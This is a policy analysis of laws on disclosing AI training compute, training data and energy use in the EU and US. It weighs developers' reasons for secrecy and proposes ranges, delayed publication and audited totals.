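The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that it postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028. The disclosure duties for general-purpose models stayed the same. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* concluded before the final vote that the delay would not directly affect enforcement against model developers.

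The Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the Office alone now oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This puts one regulator in charge of both a chatbot and the model behind it, but doesn't make more information public.

Enforcement began a week later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers, including people who work with model providers. This could matter for compute figures, because regulators otherwise rely heavily on companies' own calculations.

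Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. These companies had either not published a data summary or not answered earlier informal questions. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside testers and how they monitor use.

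When the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv about the requests, she did not mention training compute or energy use. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the investigation into data summaries was still under way. The AI Office may not have enough people to check many technical files. Lawfare cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

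### The United States

American rules have changed more often. The table gives the main ones, with RAISE as amended after its signing in December 2025.

| Rule | Threshold | Information | Recipient | In effect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 FLOP for a model | Training plans, security measures, safety-test results | Commerce Department | January 2024 to January 2025 | None in the order |
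| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents | The public, with incidents going to the state | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California's AB 2013 | None | Summary of training datasets | The public | 1 January 2026 | None in the law itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Safety framework, serious incidents | The public, with incidents going to the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

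President Biden's executive order came closest to creating a national register of large training runs. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training run above 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make these reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

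President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released the following month. xAI may still have had to report it, because the order covered planned training and xAI had finished the model's initial training in January. The reports went to the government, so the public would not have received a FLOP figure even if the order had remained in force.

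SB 53 is the clearest case of a law that uses compute as its threshold without requiring developers to publish the figure. A developer must add up the compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. If the total is above 10^26 FLOP, the developer must publish a report when it releases the model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Larger developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. None of them has to publish the total compute, the hardware, the training time or the energy use.

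If a developer states that SB 53 required it to publish a report on a model, the model must have used more than 10^26 FLOP. A report without such a statement is weaker evidence of that, because companies can voluntarily publish reports on smaller models. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office within New York's financial regulator.

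California's AB 2013 applies regardless of a model's size. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares it with the EU's data summary requirement because both call for a high-level public description of training data. Under AB 2013, developers must describe the sources of their datasets, whether they bought or licensed any of them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. They must also give the number of data points, though a general range is enough. xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

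The federal government has also tried to limit state rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect as planned three weeks later.

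### Energy reports from data centres

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their electricity use, water use and other figures every year. Fewer than 400 H100s, with their servers, would reach that level. The first reports were due in September 2024. Each member state sets its own penalties. The figures go into a European database, where totals by country are public but the details of individual sites are confidential.

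These reports can't be used to identify AI training, because operators report electricity use for the whole site. They also cover only sites in the EU, which excludes the largest known training sites, such as those in Texas and Tennessee.

In the United States, electricity suppliers report their sales to the Energy Information Administration by broad type of customer. Data centres generally fall into the commercial group, together with offices and shops. Some states require more. A 2025 Texas law applies to new grid connections of 75 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 40,000 to 50,000 H100s. The customer must disclose what backup generators it has and whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps the grid operator avoid counting the same project twice. Neither disclosure shows what the chips will be used for.

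### What securities law adds

American securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important. This test concerns the business rather than the model, so it covers large computing contracts like those in the Anthropic and SpaceX filings, but usually not the number of FLOP used to train one model, unless investors need that figure to understand a cost or a risk. A private company such as OpenAI does not have to publish regular accounts.

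### Who sees what

The table shows what the rules above require developers and data-centre operators to disclose. "If important" means that a listed company must disclose the information publicly when it matters to investors.

| Information | Public | Customers building on a model | Regulators | Investors in listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | No | EU, on request or by notification | If important |
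| Training time | No | No | EU, on request | If important |
| Energy use of a model | No | No | EU, on request, possibly an estimate | If important |
| Number of parameters | No | EU | EU, on request | If important |
| Size of training data | Broad ranges in the EU and California | Same as the public | EU, number of data points on request | If important |
| Sources of training data | Summaries in the EU and California | EU, type and origin | EU, more detail on request | If important |
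| Energy use of a data centre | EU, totals by country | No | EU, by site | If important |
| Spending on compute and major contracts | Through company filings | Through company filings | Securities regulators | Yes, if important |

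## Should developers publish more than they do?

Developers have good reasons to keep their training methods and detailed data mixes secret. Those reasons are much weaker for totals, such as the FLOP or electricity that went into a model, because a total reveals little about how to build the model. It is less clear how much publishing the totals would help.

### Competition

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" as a reason for withholding the model's size, hardware and training compute. Other developers gave similar reasons in their responses to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues report that, for 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it withholds the information because it is proprietary and "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that "specific numbers of FLOPs, along with parameters, could give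 competitors an idea" of its approach when combined with details of the architecture and training data.

Google is right that the figures reveal more together. By the short formula, a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could mean a trillion active parameters and 83 trillion tokens, or half as many parameters and twice as many tokens. A competitor that also knew the number of active parameters could work out the number of tokens. But this is a reason to withhold either the FLOP total or the parameter count, and Google withholds both.

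Even if a developer published only a FLOP total, competitors could compare it with benchmark scores to help judge whether the developer had improved its model through a larger training run or better methods. That would help them decide whether to buy more chips or look for better methods themselves. Researchers also want the total to help work out what improved the model, so a developer can't publish it for them without helping its competitors.

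However, competitors already know more than the public does. Google and SpaceXAI both compete with Anthropic and supply it with computing capacity, and OpenAI has estimated Anthropic's power capacity for its own investors. Competitors can't determine the size of a particular training run from this information, but they can probably estimate it more closely.

A data mix or training recipe would be far more valuable. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data made training 12 times as efficient. A competitor that learned the mix could get some of that gain without running the experiments needed to find it.

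IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for both their final training runs and their R&D to the index. IBM also estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, with $4 million going to data processing and $2 million each to searching for good training settings, the final pre-training run, and post-training and related experiments. Denain and Wu had to estimate this kind of breakdown for other companies. IBM isn't competing to train the largest models, though, so its openness is weak evidence that OpenAI could do the same without losing much.

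Competition doesn't explain every omission. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in the index's 2024 edition but disclosed no provider in 2025, when its reliance on Microsoft was already well known.

### Safety and security

OpenAI also cited "safety implications" as a reason for withholding details of GPT-4. It planned to share more technical details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It still hasn't published the model's training compute.

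One safety concern is that disclosure could speed up a race between developers. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper on models that companies use for their own research, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that if a company revealed a large shift of compute towards internal use, its competitors might feel they had to accelerate too.

Secrecy can also encourage racing. Outside estimates of xAI's largest training run in 2025 ranged from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. A competitor that believed the higher figure might have rushed to match a run that never happened. Publishing the true total would reassure competitors that had overestimated it but alarm those that had underestimated it, and there is little evidence about which error is more common. Developers already publicise the figures most likely to alarm competitors, such as OpenAI's forecast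 of 30 gigawatts by 2030, so withholding FLOP totals probably does little to slow a race.

The security argument against disclosure is stronger for details than for totals. In its response to the index, Google said that disclosing its data sources could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material where a developer will collect it. A list of websites could help them do that, and a plan of a data centre's power lines and cooling equipment could help a saboteur. A token count or the company's total capacity in gigawatts wouldn't help with either attack. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their models from theft, information that seems more sensitive than a FLOP total.

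According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), computer security companies also opposed transparency on the grounds of trade secrets and innovation, but transparency increased anyway and doesn't appear to have crippled the industry. The comparison is imperfect because publishing a software flaw helps people fix it, while publishing a compute total doesn't directly fix anything.

### Lawsuits and antitrust

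Copyright owners have sued several developers over their training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A detailed list of sources would help other owners decide whether to sue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* argues that a developer might therefore rationally choose to break a disclosure law. The most likely way to enforce California's AB 2013 carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so it would take at least 600,000 violations to match Anthropic's settlement.

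This explains why a company would stay silent, but it doesn't give the public a good reason to accept that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold information about data, such as protecting intellectual property, but warns that secrecy can also hide the use of unlicensed material. The argument also has little to do with compute, because no one could work out from a FLOP total whether a developer had copied a particular book.

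Antitrust law gives developers a reason to be careful about how they share information. Competitors that privately exchange plans for future capacity could use them to agree on how much to build or what to charge. Publishing is less risky because customers and regulators see the same figures, although companies can also signal to each other by publicly announcing future plans. Publishing totals for completed training runs is safer still. Wan and colleagues scored five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and found their disclosures remarkably similar, but knew of no evidence that the group had coordinated them.

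### Would disclosure help?

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three fallacies in laws on training data, each a gap that policymakers overlook when they assume disclosure will achieve their goals.

The **specification gap** is the difference between what a law requires developers to disclose and what they would have to disclose to meet the law's goal. For example, people who want to know whether a model was trained on their personal information would need some way to search the training data, but the law requires developers to publish only a general summary. The table makes the same comparison for compute and energy.

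| Goal | Minimum disclosure |
|---|---|
| Check whether training runs are growing on trend | Training compute of successive models, counted the same way |
| Separate the effects of compute and better methods | Training compute by phase, and the inference compute used in tests |
| Plan electricity supplies | Power capacity of each site by date, and its average load |
| Estimate a model's environmental impact | Energy used for R&D, the final training run and inference, with locations |

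One FLOP total for each model would therefore meet the first goal but not the others.

The **enforcement gap** is the difference between requiring a disclosure and making sure it is accurate. The main example in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* is American food labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agencies responsible later gave up on checking labels this way. The same gap exists for compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regulation provides an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a company has reported every relevant run.

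Compute is easier to check than data in one respect, because it requires chips, electricity and money. Outsiders could reject a reported total that exceeded what the developer's chips could supply. An understated total would be harder to catch, since the developer could say the remaining chips were used to serve customers or run experiments. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research service, also discusses undeclared runs, for which a regulator would have no figure to check.

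The **impact gap** is the difference between disclosing information and changing what companies do. Consumers may not understand a disclosure or have a better product to switch to. Companies can also respond in unexpected ways. After an American law required food labels to list sesame, more products listed it, because companies risked less by reporting too much than too little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes the related concern of "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

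This gap matters less for compute if the goal is better knowledge. Forecasters and regulators could use a model's FLOP total straight away, even though few people would choose a chatbot by it. The gap is larger for energy, because the goal is often to reduce emissions. Business customers could favour more efficient models only if they had comparable figures. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* reports that Amazon's cloud business gives customers externally verified emissions figures by service and region, but no figure per token. Microsoft's emissions dashboard doesn't separate AI from other services.

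### Would a single FLOP figure mislead?

A FLOP total counts every operation equally, but some kinds of training improve a model much more per FLOP than others. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, at its "high" setting. The additional training took relatively little compute, yet the score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on hard mathematics problems rose from 50% to 95%. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning during the test. A reader who saw only the two training totals would expect the models to perform much more similarly. This is a good reason to publish separate figures for pre-training and reinforcement learning rather than withhold both.

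The total also depends on the counting rules. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model and calculations that the chips repeat only to save memory. It accepts two methods, a formula based on the model's architecture and a simpler approximation that multiplies chip time by peak speed, without adjusting for utilisation. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the approximation gives 9.5 × 10^24 using the chips' 16-bit peak and 1.9 × 10^25 using their 8-bit peak. Only the last is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Forum calls the formula more precise and often preferable, but a company publishing a total would need to state which method it had used.

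Google told the index that it endorses the Forum's method, so the lack of a standard doesn't explain why it withholds its totals. Lack of a standard is a more reasonable excuse for environmental figures, where Google says the industry has no standard methods. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also finds that companies report environmental impacts differently and calls standards crucial.

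When a law attaches duties to a compute threshold, developers have a reason to stay just below it. They could move work into distillation or fine-tuning, or divide a training run in ways the rules don't count. This incentive comes from the duties rather than from publishing compute figures. Marketing can create the opposite incentive, since a company may want its model to sound as large as possible. Either incentive could distort the published figures, so someone independent should check them.

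### Four ways to publish more

Developers that don't publish full details can still share information in summary, in confidence or after a delay. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving "normalised" or high-level figures for how a company divides its compute. If the figures can't be summarised safely, they recommend reporting them confidentially to regulators or sharing them with outside experts under non-disclosure agreements. For information about how models are related, they suggest telling auditors and regulators first and publishing after a short delay. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes giving information about a model's development only to governments, and information about its risks to governments, other developers and independent experts.

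Regulators already use broad ranges for training data, and the EU publishes national totals from confidential data-centre reports. The table compares how these approaches could work for training compute.

| Design | What outsiders could infer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Range covering one order of magnitude | The total, within about a factor of three | Successive models can fall in the same range |
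| Exact total after a year | Whether past runs followed the trend | Too late for anyone assessing a new model |
| Confidential reports with a published industry total | How fast the industry's compute is growing | No link between a model's compute and its capabilities |
| Check by an auditor | Whether a company's figure is accurate | The auditor needs access to sensitive records |

A range would be a big improvement for a model such as GPT-4, since Epoch AI's estimate of its compute could be wrong by a factor of about 31. But frontier training compute grows tenfold in about 17 months at the current rate, so a range often couldn't show whether a new model was on trend. Rounding to one significant figure would work better. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), the index's entry for GPT-4, uses that standard for disclosing the size of the training data. A FLOP total rounded this way would be wrong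 by a factor of 1.5 at most.

Waiting a year to publish an exact compute total would make it much less useful to competitors. If training runs kept growing at the current rate, the largest would by then be about five times as big. Researchers studying scaling could still use the figure, because they need accurate totals more than recent ones.

An industry total would hide individual companies' figures fairly well. Epoch AI's median estimates for five developers in December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If that were an official total, OpenAI could subtract its own 1.7 million and learn that the other four had 4.4 million between them, but not how much each had. The public would have to trust the regulator, though, and Partnership on AI argues that private disclosure can't build the trust that public information does.

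*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an auditor could check compute use. A data-centre operator would keep a register of the work its chips had done, and the auditor would check that the register accounted for enough of the available chip time. The auditor could then repeat part of a declared training run in a data centre both sides trusted, to confirm that the work had happened. The system is meant to detect secret training runs under an international agreement, but the same records could support a published FLOP total.

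Auditors would also need the freedom to publish what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI both said publicly in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But Reuters, citing people familiar with the talks, reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that the companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

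An audit of compute should cause fewer disputes than a safety evaluation, because the auditor could publish just one sentence confirming that the total was accurate to within, say, 10%. A developer could also combine the designs by giving a regulator an audited total when it releases a model, publishing the rounded figure the same day, and adding a breakdown by training phase a year later.
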